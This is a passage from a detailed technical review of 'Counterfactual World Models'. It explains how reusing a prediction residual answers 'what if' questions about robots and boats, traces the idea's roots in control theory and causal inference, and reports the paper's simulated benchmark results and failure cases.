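The paper's main experiments can't test either condition, because both held by design. The researchers drew the action in each evaluated step at random from the full range of commands, independently of the disturbance. They leave it to future work to study logs from operators who perceived more than the recording contains. This is a considerable gap for robotics, because a person steering a robot remotely may well react to wind or slippage that the camera misses.

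### Precursors in statistics and control

*Counterfactual World Models* notes that, in causal inference, Pearl's three steps amount to reusing the residual when the model is an *additive-noise model*, which represents an outcome as a function of its causes plus an independent random term. One subtracts the function's value from the observed outcome to get the noise, changes the action, and adds the same noise to the function's new value. The result is exact because the model assumes that the noise is a separate term.

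Control engineers developed similar arithmetic to keep machines on target. Sariyildiz, Oboe and Ohnishi (2019), in *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control and Its Applications*, trace one line of work to the 1960s and to the *disturbance observer* that Kouhei Ohnishi proposed in 1983 for a servo motor. The observer compares the motor's measured behaviour with what a simple model implies, attributes the difference to a disturbance, and passes the estimate to the controller, which compensates for it. In 1987 Ohnishi treated everything a linear model missed, including the machine's own nonlinear behaviour, as a single fictitious disturbance, and controlled a robot arm without a precise model of it. The residual in the boat example also mixes different effects, combining the effect of the current with any error in the forecast.

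*Model predictive control* comes closer to the formula. Such a controller uses a model to compare possible sequences of commands, carries out the start of the best one and then plans again. If the model is slightly wrong, the machine can settle at a constant distance from its target, which engineers call an offset. *Offset-free* versions often add a correction d to the predicted output:

corrected prediction = model's prediction + d.

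The controller estimates d from the gap between measured and predicted outputs and applies the same estimate to every command it considers, just as residual reuse applies one residual to every heading. *A Novel Approach to Disturbance Rejection in Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021) reports that this output correction is common in industrial controllers, and that designers choose the form of the disturbance model without regard to the disturbance actually affecting the system. This works because, in the standard linear framework described in *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020), the machine only has to follow a target that eventually settles at a constant value.

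*Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) still uses the idea, building a constant output correction into controllers that work from recorded inputs and outputs. The method doesn't cover systems that accumulate their inputs indefinitely, as a boat's position accumulates its speed, because the controller can't tell a constant disturbance from the system's own accumulation.

In *iterative learning control*, a controller uses the error from one run of a task to adjust its commands for the next. Bristow, Tharayil and Alleyne (2006) give the example of a robot that performs a task, returns to its home position and comes to rest before repeating it. In the handbook chapter *Iterative Learning Control*, Bristow and co-authors write that the method requires anywhere from a few to tens of runs, and that published studies commonly report errors several orders of magnitude below those of ordinary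 feedback controllers.

The nearest relative in machine learning is twenty years old. Abbeel, Quigley and Ng (2006), in *Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning*, combined a crude model with a small number of real trials. Lecture notes on the method, the University of Washington's *Iterative Learning Control*, give its central step. After each trial, the method adds a correction to the model for every moment t:

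new model(s, a) = old model(s, a) + [sₜ₊₁ − old model(sₜ, aₜ)],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at that moment of the trial, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that followed. For the same state and a different action, this is residual reuse exactly.

The notes compare the method to archery. An archer whose arrow lands to one side, because of wind or a badly adjusted sight, can aim the same distance to the other side without having to explain the error. The real trial shows where the arrow lands, and the crude model is used only to predict how a change of aim would move it. In a test with a radio-controlled car, the texture of the carpet was enough to push the car off the path planned with a linear model. The theory behind the method assumes a deterministic system, however, so the corrections are for errors that recur on every trial, not for a one-off gust.

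The control methods all use the latest error to improve the next command or attempt, so the disturbance has to last or return. A counterfactual question is about an event that has already happened, so the error is useful even if the current lasted only one step. But a controller soon gets another measurement and can correct a poor estimate, whereas nobody measures where the boat would have landed under the other heading. The reasons for applying the residual from one action to another therefore have to be sound in advance.

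Supplying such reasons is the paper's main addition to the older work. In an additive-noise model, the effects add by assumption, and control theorists have mostly analysed their corrections with known models, often linear ones. Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku instead argue from physics that separate forces have nearly additive effects over a short step, and they extend the argument to features that a network learned from images. Their results on training and hidden information are largely standard statistics applied to world models, but they show what an existing model and its logs must provide before anyone applies the rule.

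## Whether ordinary data can determine what would have happened

Residual reuse assumes a coupling, but one might hope to learn it from enough logged trips. An ordinary world model can't do this because it returns only averages. A generative model learns the probability of each landing spot under each heading, so it is the best candidate if data alone can determine the coupling.

Such a model typically draws random noise and turns it into an outcome. Let T_a be the function that does this under action a. If T_a is invertible, as in the models known as normalising flows, one can run it backwards from the observed landing spot to the noise that would have produced it, and then feed that noise into the function for the other action:

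estimated outcome under a′ = T_a′(T_a⁻¹(observed outcome)).

This is Pearl's three-step procedure with learned equations, so it doesn't require effects to be additive, as residual reuse does. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) reports that Nick Pawlowski and colleagues proposed the approach in 2020 for several families of generative model but didn't analyse whether the data determine the answer.

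### Two worlds with the same data

*Counterfactual World Models* shows the difficulty with a single hidden number U, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under action a, the outcome is U. Under a′, there are two possibilities:

- In a *matched* world, the outcome is again U.
- In a *mirrored* world, the outcome is 1 − U.

Suppose someone takes action a and observes 0.2. Action a′ would have given 0.2 in the matched world and 0.8 in the mirrored one.

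Records of single actions can't show which world produced them. The worlds are identical under a. Under a′, the probability that the outcome is at most t is t in the matched world. In the mirrored world, it is the probability that U is at least 1 − t, which is also t. A billion records of each action would therefore give flat histograms in both worlds. Choosing the actions at random wouldn't help, because each event would still involve only one action.

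The average effect of switching actions is zero in both worlds, and a model can learn this. In the matched world, the effect is zero in every event. In the mirrored world, switching adds 0.6 to an outcome of 0.2 and subtracts 0.6 from an outcome of 0.8.

Residual reuse gives 0.2, because the model predicts 0.5 for both actions and the predictions cancel. Rank preservation also gives 0.2. This is correct in the matched world but off by 0.6 in the mirrored one. Over all events in the mirrored world, residual reuse has a mean squared error of 1/3, four times the error from predicting 0.5 every time.

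The mirrored world is plausible, as the worn motors running in reverse showed. A smoothness requirement doesn't rule it out, because 1 − U varies as gradually as U does.

### Relabelling the noise

The paper's Theorem 2.2 extends the problem to generative models that fit the data perfectly. For example, a model of a boat moving along a north–south line might put the boat 2n metres north under heading A and 5 + 2n metres north under heading B, where the noise n follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero.

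Now reverse the sign of the noise for heading B only, so that the boat lands at 5 − 2n. The bell curve is symmetric, so −n is as likely as n, and the landing spots under B keep the same average and spread. Both models therefore fit any set of logs equally well. But if the boat took heading A and landed 3 metres north, they disagree about heading B by 6 metres:

| Model | Position under A | Position under B | Noise inferred from 3 m | Answer for B |
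|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2n | 5 + 2n | 1.5 | 8 m |
| Sign reversed for B only | 2n | 5 − 2n | 1.5 | 2 m |
| Sign reversed for both | −2n | 5 − 2n | −1.5 | 8 m |

The general argument follows the same steps:

1. Start with functions T_a that reproduce the distribution of outcomes under every action.
2. For each action, choose a relabelling G_a, which is a one-to-one rearrangement of the noise values that leaves their distribution unchanged. The sign reversal is an example.
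3. Apply G_a to the noise before T_a. The rearranged noise has the same distribution as before, so the outcomes do too.
4. Work out the counterfactual again. It is now T_a′(G_a′(G_a⁻¹(T_a⁻¹(y)))), where y is the observed outcome.

The two relabellings in the middle cancel if they are the same for both actions, but otherwise they generally change the answer. The theorem's converse also holds, so any two invertible models that use the same noise distribution and fit the data perfectly differ only by a relabelling of this kind. The paper uses the physics term *gauge freedom* for a change of description that leaves every observable prediction unchanged.

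Such models get identical scores on likelihood, calibration and any other measure based only on the predicted distributions, so these scores can't be used to choose between them. Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku add that the limitation also applies to models that aren't invertible. A diffusion model may generate realistic landing spots for every heading, but its training doesn't determine which of them belongs to the trip that took place.

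The ambiguity is wider when the boat can move in two dimensions. If the noise is a pair of independent Gaussian numbers, rotating the pair by any angle leaves its distribution unchanged. Suppose one model predicts that under heading B the boat would have landed 2 metres north of the forecast. Another model, with the noise for B rotated by a quarter turn, may predict 2 metres west. Both models fit the logs equally well, as does a model with any rotation in between. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman used this rotation in 2023 to prove that learned generative models can fit their data perfectly and still give wrong counterfactuals.

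Relabelling the current in the same way for all actions doesn't change the counterfactual predictions, as the last row of the table shows. A model therefore doesn't have to recover the current itself and can represent it by any number, provided the same current gets the same number under every heading. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that for invertible models this condition is both necessary and sufficient.

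The ambiguity also disappears when the dynamics are deterministic, because there is no noise to relabel, but then there is no hidden disturbance either, and an ordinary prediction already gives the answer. The paper says that *only* deterministic dynamics leave nothing to relabel, which is slightly too strong. If the current runs north on 70% of trips and south on the rest, swapping the two labels would change their probabilities, so an invertible model with this two-valued noise has only one possible coupling. This exception requires each noise value to correspond to one outcome. Without that requirement, a model in which the drifts under the two headings are unrelated would fit the same logs.

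### An error that more data cannot remove

When the data don't determine the answer, a compromise between the candidates might still come close to it. A theorem in the paper's appendix limits how close an estimate can come in the matched and mirrored worlds. It applies to any method that takes unlimited records of both actions, plus the observed outcome y, and returns an estimate z.

Everything the method receives has the same distribution in both worlds, so the estimate can't depend on which world is real. The correct answers are y in the matched world and 1 − y in the mirrored one. The average of the two squared errors is

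½[(z − y)² + (z − (1 − y))²] = (z − ½)² + (y − ½)².

For any estimate, the squared error is at least (y − ½)² in one of the worlds, because the larger of two errors is at least their average. If the observed outcome is 0.2, this bound is 0.09, and an estimate of 0.5 achieves it because it is off by 0.3 in either world. The smallest worst-case squared error averages 1/12 over all events and approaches 1/4 for a single event whose observed outcome is close to 0 or 1.

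The figure of 1/12 is also the variance of the outcomes under a′, which is the error of the best forecast made before the event. So a method that minimizes its worst-case error across both worlds does no better by using the observed outcome. The same limits apply to estimates of the individual effect, because the observed outcome is known and any error must come from estimating the alternative outcome.

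This is a worst-case result about two chosen worlds, and it doesn't imply that mirrored worlds are common. Someone with good reason to believe that the world is the matched one should answer 0.2, but the theorem shows that they can't get that reason from the logs.

### Earlier results in economics and causal inference

Economists met the same problem when they evaluated social programmes. Suppose a randomised trial of job training finds that half of the trained group earn $20,000 and half earn $30,000, and that the untrained group's earnings are split in the same way. Training may have changed nobody's earnings, or it may have raised earnings by $10,000 for half of the participants and lowered them by the same amount for the other half. The average effect is zero in both cases, and economists can estimate it without knowing what each person would have earned in the other group, because it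 equals the difference between the two groups' average earnings.

Clements, Heckman and Smith (1994), in *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments*, showed that even an ideal experiment generally determines only the mean impact of a programme, not the median impact or the distribution of impacts, unless everyone is assumed to respond in the same way. That conventional assumption corresponds to the case where residual reuse is exact. Using earnings and employment data on women in a US job-training experiment, they got plausible results only by assuming a strong positive dependence between outcomes with and without training. The published version, *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments* (Heckman, Smith and Clements, 1997), reported that responses varied between people and that standard probability inequalities gave little information about the distribution of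 impacts.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, placed such results in a general framework. Pearl's *causal hierarchy* has three layers, which they associate with seeing, doing and imagining. These match the earlier distinction between prediction, intervention and the individual counterfactual. They proved that for almost every causal model, complete knowledge of one layer does not determine everything in the layer above. "Almost every" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

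One of their examples is a medical version of the mirrored world. A fair coin decides whether each patient receives a treatment, and half of each group survives. In one model, a second fair coin decides who survives, and the treatment makes no difference. In the other, the second coin has the opposite effect on untreated patients, so everyone who would die with treatment would live without it. No experiment can distinguish the models. But for a patient who took the treatment and died, the chance of survival without it is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second, so the treatment caused the death only in the second.

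The theorem shows that almost every model leaves at least one counterfactual question open, though others may be answerable. It assumes a finite number of variables, each with a finite number of values, so it doesn't strictly cover a boat's position, which is continuous. The proofs in *Counterfactual World Models* do cover continuous outcomes.

Data can also narrow an answer without settling it, as *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) emphasises. Suppose that in a randomised trial, 50% of patients survive with treatment and 90% survive without it. Then at least 40% of all patients would die with treatment but live without it. Since 50% die with treatment, at least 80% of those deaths would not have happened without it. The equal survival rates in the example of Bareinboim and colleagues give no such bound, and neither do the flat histograms of the matched and mirrored worlds.

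The closest precedent is the work of Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman. Their opening example is almost the same as the one with U and 1 − U. They find that unlimited data don't determine what would have happened, even when the causal structure is known and nothing hidden influences the choice of action. They also prove that the data do determine it if the outcome is a single continuous number that always increases with a single hidden factor, under every action, which is the setting in which rank preservation works. They credit an earlier version of this result to Chaochao Lu and colleagues.

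For other cases, Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku propose a test. After training one generative model, they train a second to fit the data equally well while making its counterfactuals differ as much as possible from the first model's. In an example where theory guarantees a unique answer, the second model's fit worsened as soon as its counterfactuals began to differ. In an example with two-dimensional noise, they could differ until the mean squared difference was about as large as the error from assuming that the change of action had no effect. The test shows whether a set of assumptions is strong enough to determine the answer, but not whether the assumptions are true.

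### What the theorems leave open

These results still allow a world model to learn an action's average effect, or even the full distribution of its outcomes, if the logs meet the conditions on coverage and hidden information. They also allow methods that get the coupling from another source, such as known equations, an assumption about ranks, or paired outcomes. Bareinboim and colleagues state that their theorem does not show that causal inference is impossible in general. Much of causal inference consists of finding modest assumptions that make such questions answerable.

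The results also depend on treating each event in ordinary data as having its own disturbance, unrelated to the others. Real logs may include events that share a disturbance. If the same vehicle runs forwards and backwards many times with the same worn motor, its records show that a motor weak in one direction is also weak in the other. Shuffled records of single steps would hide this coupling.

The theorems apply to residual reuse as they do to any other method. Logs can sometimes show that its assumption is false, as they did for the worn motors' larger command, but they can't show that it is true. Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku acknowledge this. They also start from an assumption that logs can't confirm, that the forces are separate, but an engineer may be able to judge it. The engineer needs to know that the current pushes on the hull and doesn't change the engine's thrust, and can know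 this without being able to measure the current on any particular trip.

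## Tests from images in simulated environments

Even if an engineer knows that the current and the engine push on a boat separately, residual reuse still relies on a learned model for the effect of turning. A simulator lets researchers check the resulting estimate by returning to a saved starting state and running a different command under the same disturbance. In *Counterfactual World Models*, Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku run such tests in seven simulated environments, with a world model that receives only images and commands.

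### The environments and the training data

| Environment | System | Quantities scored |
|---|---|---|
| HandReach | Robot hand | Two wrist angles |
| Ball-in-Cup | Cup with a ball on a string | Cup's horizontal and vertical position |
| FetchReach | Robot arm | Position of the arm's tip in three dimensions |
| Liquid transport | Glass of water | Glass's horizontal position |
| BlueROV2 | Underwater vehicle | Sine of the pitch angle |
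| Push-T | Pusher and a block | Pusher's position in two dimensions |
| Racetrack | Car on a track | Heading and offset from the lane |

In all seven environments, the hidden disturbance is an actuator offset, a fault that adds a fixed amount to a command. In HandReach it shifts the target of the wrist's servo motors, as a miscalibrated servo would, and in BlueROV2 it changes the thrust.

Each episode has three steps. A controller built for the task chooses the first two commands, which brings the system into a typical working state. The third is random, with every permitted value equally likely. Each step has its own disturbance, unrelated to the others. To test a model, the simulator returns to the start of the third step and tries three other random commands under the same disturbance. The HandReach test uses 128 starting states with 128 disturbances each, and its steps last 0.16 seconds.

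The training data contain no such replays. Each environment has 8,192 episodes with one outcome per step, and the researchers used 6,553 of these for fitting. A frozen encoder, either MAE or one of two sizes of DINOv2, processes each image, and a small transformer learns to predict how the features will change after a given command. The researchers chose the transformer's size and training settings by its error on held-out ordinary outcomes, and used the alternative outcomes only for the final scoring.

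### What the scores measure

The main score is the counterfactual R², the share of the variance in the true alternative outcomes that a method explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average alternative outcome).

A perfect method scores 100%. Always answering with the overall average scores 0%, and anything worse is negative. The researchers compared residual reuse with four references:

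- *The predictor alone* is the same trained network, with the same weights, but without the observed outcome.
- *The oracle without the outcome* knows the true simulator and the full starting state, and averages over the disturbances that might have occurred. No method that ignores the outcome can have a lower expected squared error.
- *Copying* assumes that the other command would have led to the same outcome as the actual one.
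- *Shuffling* applies the correction with an outcome from the same starting state but a different disturbance.

The researchers set the strength of the disturbances so that the oracle would score about 50%. This means the disturbances account for about half of the variance in the alternative outcomes, and a model that ignores the observed outcome can't explain that half.

### Main results

The scores below are percentages, with ranges over the three encoders. Racetrack is missing because the researchers give no image-based counterfactual scores for it.

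| Environment | Copying | Predictor alone | Oracle without the outcome | Features corrected | Corrected after the readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HandReach | 7.5–9.0 | 38.1–39.9 | 49.1 | 82.3–83.3 | 85.6–86.6 |
| Ball-in-Cup | 6.7–7.5 | 39.1–42.4 | 51.1 | 83.3–92.0 | 87.6–94.2 |
| FetchReach | 43.2–43.5 | 44.3–45.6 | 50.0 | 94.0–94.1 | 95.4–95.7 |
| Liquid transport | 7.4–8.3 | 42.1–43.6 | 50.6 | 73.4–82.3 | 91.1–94.8 |
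| BlueROV2 | 2.3–2.8 | 30.7–33.5 | 51.8 | 46.1–53.0 | 70.7–74.2 |
| BlueROV2, 16 times the data | 2.3–2.8 | 45.7–47.4 | 51.8 | 65.9–72.2 | 90.1–93.5 |
| Push-T (failed an eligibility check) | 4.2–5.1 | 18.3–29.9 | 51.0 | 57.3–64.5 | 75.5–80.3 |

In the first four environments, correction after the readout roughly doubled the explained variance without changing the network. It also beat the oracle by at least 36 points. Better ordinary prediction couldn't have produced that result, because the oracle's predictions are already as good as possible without using the outcome.

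The shuffling test checks that the gain comes from the right event. If effects add, the correction replaces the true disturbance with an unrelated one of the same variance, giving twice the oracle's squared error. When the disturbance accounts for half the variance, the expected score is 1 − 2 × ½ = 0. With the correction applied to features, the measured scores ranged from −14.6% to 6.3%, so using an outcome from the wrong event is worse than using none.

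Copying did much better in FetchReach than elsewhere because changing the command there moves the arm's tip less, relative to how much the tip's position varies between events. Even in FetchReach, the correction explained more than twice as much of the variance as copying did.

Most of the remaining error comes from learning. With exact averages from the simulator instead of a trained predictor, residual reuse would score 98.3% in HandReach, 99.8% in Ball-in-Cup and 100% in the other four environments in the table. In HandReach with MAE, the learned version scored 85.6%. Less than 2 of the missing 14.4 points come from the hand's physics, and the rest come from errors in the learned action contrast and the readout.

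In the first four environments, correcting the features themselves scored 73.4–94.1%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the labels that a readout needs, although the researchers still used a readout to score the result. The readout added 1.4 to 4.3 points in the first three and 12.1 to 17.7 points in liquid transport. On BlueROV2 with the standard amount of data, the method clearly beat the oracle with the readout but roughly matched it without. Someone with a robot like BlueROV2 and no sensor data for fitting a readout would get much less from the method.

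### Other encoders, fingertips and an outside force

The researchers repeated the comparison with four more frozen encoders: DINOv3, EVA-02, and two trained to match images with text, CLIP and SigLIP 2. In the first four environments, wherever an encoder passed the eligibility checks, correction after the readout scored 81.0–95.3%, compared with 34.7–45.4% for the predictors alone. DINOv3 had the best score of all seven encoders in HandReach (88.8%) and Ball-in-Cup (95.0%). Scores varied more in BlueROV2, from 59.7% for EVA-02 to 75.5% for DINOv3 on the standard data. The theory allows any frozen encoder with sufficient features, but the choice of encoder still affected how well a small predictor learned the action contrast from limited data.

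A wrist angle is easy to correct because the servo acts on it directly. Fingertip positions depend on the wrist nonlinearly, through the geometry of the hand. The researchers kept the same HandReach predictors and trained a new readout for seven fingertip coordinates, chosen from 39 recorded coordinates by rules fixed before scoring. With MAE, correcting the features scored 83.6%, against 39.8% for the predictor alone and 53.0% for the oracle, so the correction isn't limited to quantities that respond linearly.

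All the disturbances so far act through the command, whereas a current or a gust pushes from outside. The researchers therefore replaced the servo offset with an external force on the palm, whose effect on the wrist depends on the hand's posture. With new training data, the correction scored 88.7% with MAE and 86.9% with the smaller DINOv2, compared with 39–40% for the predictors alone and 50% for the oracle. With exact averages, it would score 99.9%, slightly better than for the servo offset. The correction can therefore work for outside forces, while some faults that act through the command, such as a worn motor, are much harder to correct.

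### More data and better predictors

The researchers also varied the number of training episodes, using MAE and correction after the readout:

| Environment | 819 episodes | 6,553 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| HandReach | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Ball-in-Cup | 80.8% | 94.2% |
| FetchReach | 90.7% | 95.7% |
| Liquid transport | 83.9% | 94.8% |

Even with 819 episodes, every score is well above the oracle's. The learned action contrast can therefore be fairly crude and still useful, because much of the answer comes from the observed outcome.

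BlueROV2 needed more episodes. Its score with MAE rose from 73.6% with the standard collection to 88.2% with four times as many episodes and 93.5% with sixteen times as many. Averaging three trained predictors raised the 93.5% to 94.1%. Over the same range of episodes, the predictor alone improved from 31.1% to 47.4%, still below the oracle's 51.8%. Collecting 128,000 episodes is easy in a simulator but would be hard with a real underwater vehicle.

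Outside a simulator, an engineer can judge a predictor only by its error on ordinary outcomes, which can be misleading. Choosing training settings by this error reduced it by 8–17%. Counterfactual accuracy improved or stayed about the same in five of six environments, but in Push-T it fell from 83.8% to 76.5%. The new Push-T predictor was more accurate across the features as a whole but less accurate about how the command moves the pusher. Residual reuse depends on predicting the command's effect accurately, but errors in that effect make up only a small part of the ordinary error.

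### A check on larger datasets

The check on maze and block-pushing data also concerns this ordinary error. Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku used a second network to try to predict the first one's errors. The three datasets, two of mazes and one of block-pushing, came from other researchers. They tested DINOv2 features on all three, and features from V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, on the two mazes. In these five tests, the second network's correction slightly increased the squared error on new episodes, by between 0.002% and 0.019%. The researchers had decided beforehand that an improvement of more than 1% would count as a failure. When they planted errors of about 0.5%, 1% and 2%, the procedure removed 0.42%, 0.82% and 1.62%. Dividing the maze images into smaller patches also left nothing to correct.

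This is good evidence that ordinary training can get close to the average outcome, but weaker evidence about the action contrast. Suppose one command moves a vehicle half a metre forwards and another moves it half a metre back, while unpredictable influences move it with a standard deviation of 10 metres. A predictor that ignores the command adds 0.25 to the unavoidable squared error of 100, an increase of 0.25%. That is smaller than any error the researchers planted, yet the predictor's action contrast is zero instead of 1 metre. The datasets also contain no replays of an event with another command, so they can't be used to score counterfactual predictions.

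### When part of the disturbance persists

In the main tests, every step has a new disturbance, so earlier images contain no information about it. Many real faults last longer than one step. A servo with a lasting offset, for example, misses its target in the same direction each time, and a model with some memory could learn to predict the error before the next command.

To vary this, the researchers combined a persistent component with one that is new at each step. If b is the persistent component at step t, η the new one and α the new one's share of the variance, the underlying signal is

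g = √(1 − α) · b + √α · η.

A function that limits its size then turns the signal into the offset. The scores for HandReach with MAE and a single input image were:

| New share (α) | Predictor alone | Oracle without the outcome | Corrected after the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 71.7% | 81.1% | 91.4% |
| 50% | 57.4% | 67.8% | 89.4% |
| 75% | 45.8% | 56.4% | 87.9% |
| 100% | 38.1% | 49.1% | 85.6% |

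For the first three rows, the oracle also knows the earlier disturbances. As more of the disturbance becomes unpredictable, the predictor loses 34 points and the corrected version loses 6. A more persistent disturbance also changes where the hand is when the test begins, so the rows aren't a perfectly controlled comparison.

The table also shows that using the outcome helps more when more of the disturbance is new. The advantage over the oracle is 36 points when all of the disturbance is new and 10 points when a quarter of it is. In the main benchmark all of it is new, which is the condition where residual reuse helps most.

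Giving the predictor more images should have helped it with persistent disturbances, since the result of an earlier command reveals part of the current offset. In four environments with α at 50%, going from one image to three changed the predictor's score by between −2.3 and +2.1 points, and the corrected score by between −4.5 and +1.6. Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku conclude that their trained networks did not consistently gain the benefit that history offers in theory. A model that used earlier images better would be a stronger competitor than the one they tested.

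### How the eligibility rules shape the benchmark

For an environment to count towards the main comparison, networks trained to recover the scored quantities and the disturbance from image features had to reach an R² of at least 95%. Copying and the oracle without the outcome also each had to score below 60%. Without these two limits, a test could be easy for a method that ignored either the change of command or the observed outcome.

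Racetrack failed on its heading and its disturbance. Push-T failed on its disturbance, with a recovery of 93.7–94.6% for the three main encoders. BlueROV2 passed after the researchers chose a camera angle that made the scored quantities easier to recover and trained the disturbance-recovery network on four times the usual data. They call the disturbance check conservative because residual reuse doesn't have to identify the disturbance. The Push-T result supports this, since the correction worked fairly well there despite the failed check. Racetrack has no score, so it is unclear whether excluding it matters.

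The 60% limits have a less obvious consequence, which the researchers prove in an appendix. Consider a system that accumulates its movements:

new position = old position + command + disturbance.

Let A be the variance of the commands, N that of the disturbances and V that of the new position. The old position already includes the previous step's disturbance, so V is at least A + 2N. The oracle's score is 1 − N/V, which is below 60% only if N is more than 0.4V. The error from copying is the difference between two independent commands, so its score is 1 − 2A/V, which is below 60% only if A is more than 0.2V. If both conditions held, A + 2N would be greater than V, which is impossible. No such system can therefore pass both checks, even though residual reuse is exact for it.

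The boat moves roughly in this way, and it doesn't qualify for the benchmark. The researchers tested it separately, and the oracle explained 86–97% of the variance in the boat's position. Very short steps don't qualify either, because nothing moves far from its starting point and even crude methods score near 100%.

Systems that settle towards a target can pass. For example, if the new position is half the old one plus half the sum of command and disturbance, and the disturbances have twice the variance of the commands, the oracle and copying both score exactly 50%. Servo-driven machines behave somewhat like this, and their command and an offset also tend to add, so the eligible environments are ones where the rule should do well. The researchers acknowledge that their choices "can favor approximately affine responses", meaning outcomes that change in nearly constant proportion to the command.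 They also note that they set the physics using simulator outcomes alone, before looking at any learned model's results, so they didn't tune the environments to widen the gap between methods.

The size of that gap still depends partly on the experimental design. If the disturbance accounted for a tenth of the variance, the oracle would score 90% and no correction could improve on it by more than 10 points. The share of the oracle's squared error that the correction removes is a more transferable measure. In the first four environments, it ranges from 72% in HandReach to 91% in FetchReach, both with MAE.

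The scores also cover less than the environments' names can suggest. Ball-in-Cup is scored on the cup but not the ball, liquid transport on the glass but not the water, and Push-T on the pusher but not the block. The scored parts are mostly those that the command moves directly. Contact between the pusher and the block is one of the cases where the rule does not hold.

The random third command is another favourable condition, because it guarantees that the training data cover the whole range of alternatives. The benchmark doesn't measure how much accuracy would fall if the data came only from a working controller.

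### Missing comparisons

The paper and its appendices do not compare residual reuse with any other method for individual counterfactuals. The four references either do not use the observed outcome or use it crudely. Comparisons with them show that the outcome is useful, but not that residual reuse is the best way to use it.

Some comparisons would have been easy to add. BlueROV2 and liquid transport each have a single scored number, so the rank-preservation rule of Wu and colleagues could apply. The researchers had already trained networks to recover the disturbance from images for the eligibility checks. A second network could have predicted the outcome from the recovered disturbance and the other command, which would be Pearl's procedure with learned parts. That method would need disturbance labels, which are rarely available outside a simulator, but it would show how much accuracy residual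 reuse loses by not using them. Published results can't replace these comparisons. Nam and colleagues, for example, tested Causal-JEPA on questions about collision videos, which measure something else.

A comparison might not have changed the ranking much in the eligible environments. Where effects add almost exactly, any rule suited to additive systems should produce nearly the same answer given perfect knowledge. It is still unknown which method learns best from a few thousand episodes of images.

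There is also no test on real hardware. A relevant precedent is *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025), which describes a world model that learned corrections to its own internal predictions from a small amount of data in a new setting, and transferred from simulation to images from a real robot. Those corrections address a lasting mismatch between simulator and robot, whereas residual reuse has to work from a single event. A hardware test of residual reuse would need a repeatable disturbance. For instance, an engineer could impose the same servo offset twice and try a different command each time.

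Other researchers can't yet easily rerun the simulated tests either. Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku refer several times to a code release with configuration files, random seeds and further results. But the only address they print is for stable-pretraining, the general training library they used, and no public repository for the experiments was known as of early December 2026.

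## Where the rule fails and whether failure can be foreseen

The main benchmark uses only actuator offsets, which suit residual reuse. *Counterfactual World Models* also tests cases where effects don't add. It measures the resulting error with the *interaction ratio*, ρ, which is the squared error of residual reuse with exact average predictions, divided by that of the best prediction that ignores the outcome. Residual reuse is exact when ρ is 0, and less accurate than ignoring the outcome when ρ is above 1. More training data can't reduce ρ, because the ratio excludes any error from learning.

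### Faults that scale the command

To see how a gain fault differs from an offset, the researchers turned one gradually into the other. They added this disturbance to each command:

σε[(1 − λ) + λu],

where σ sets the size of the fault, ε is random and u is the command as a fraction of its maximum. At λ = 0 the fault adds the same amount to every command. At λ = 1 it is a pure gain fault, which has no effect on a zero command and changes direction when the command does.

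A simple model predicts ρ. Suppose a servo settles at a position proportional to the command u plus the disturbance, and u is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Then u averages 0 and u² averages 1/3.

- A prediction that ignores the outcome misses the fault's whole effect under the alternative command u′. The average square of this error is proportional to (1 − λ)² + λ²/3.
- Residual reuse carries over the fault's effect under the actual command u instead of u′. The error is proportional to λ(u′ − u), and its average square to λ²(1/3 + 1/3) = 2λ²/3.

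Dividing the second by the first gives

ρ = 2λ² / (3[(1 − λ)² + λ²/3]).

By this formula the correction stops helping at a λ of about 0.63. The simulators agree closely with it:

| λ | ρ from the formula | ρ in HandReach | ρ in Ball-in-Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (offset) | 0 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1 (gain fault) | 2 | 2.01 | 1.97 |

The ratio reaches 2 because the alternative command is equally likely to point in the same direction or the opposite one. On average, the residual is therefore unrelated to the correction needed for the alternative command, as in the shuffling test, so using the residual doubles the squared error.

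The researchers also trained new predictors on HandReach images for each kind of fault. The scores below are counterfactual R² in percent, and ranges span the results for MAE and the smaller DINOv2.

| λ | Predictor alone | Oracle without the outcome | Features corrected | Corrected after the readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.1–39.9 | 49.1 | 82.3–82.4 | 85.6–86.1 |
| 0.5 | 41.0–43.3 | 52.9 | 70.5–70.6 | 66.3–67.4 |
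| 1 | 41.4–41.6 | 52.4 | 6.4–11.0 | −12.8 to −11.8 |

With a pure gain fault, correction after the readout does worse than always answering with the overall average, and much worse than leaving the prediction uncorrected. Learning isn't the main cause, since even exact averages would give only −1.1%. With a half-and-half mixture, correction still clearly improves on the oracle, so the rule tolerates some scaling.

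An average over many pairs of commands hides how much ρ varies between pairs. For a pure gain fault and a single pair, the same reasoning gives ρ = (1 − u/u′)². In the earlier example of the five worn motors, ρ is 0.25 when the actual command is 10 metres and the alternative is 20, 1 when they are 20 and 10, and 4 when they are 10 and −10. The correction therefore helps only if the alternative command is in the same direction as the actual one and more than half as large.

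Shorter steps don't help either, because halving the step halves both the error and the fault's effect, so their ratio stays the same. On a simulated pendulum, ρ for a gain fault stayed near 2.06 at every step duration the researchers tried.

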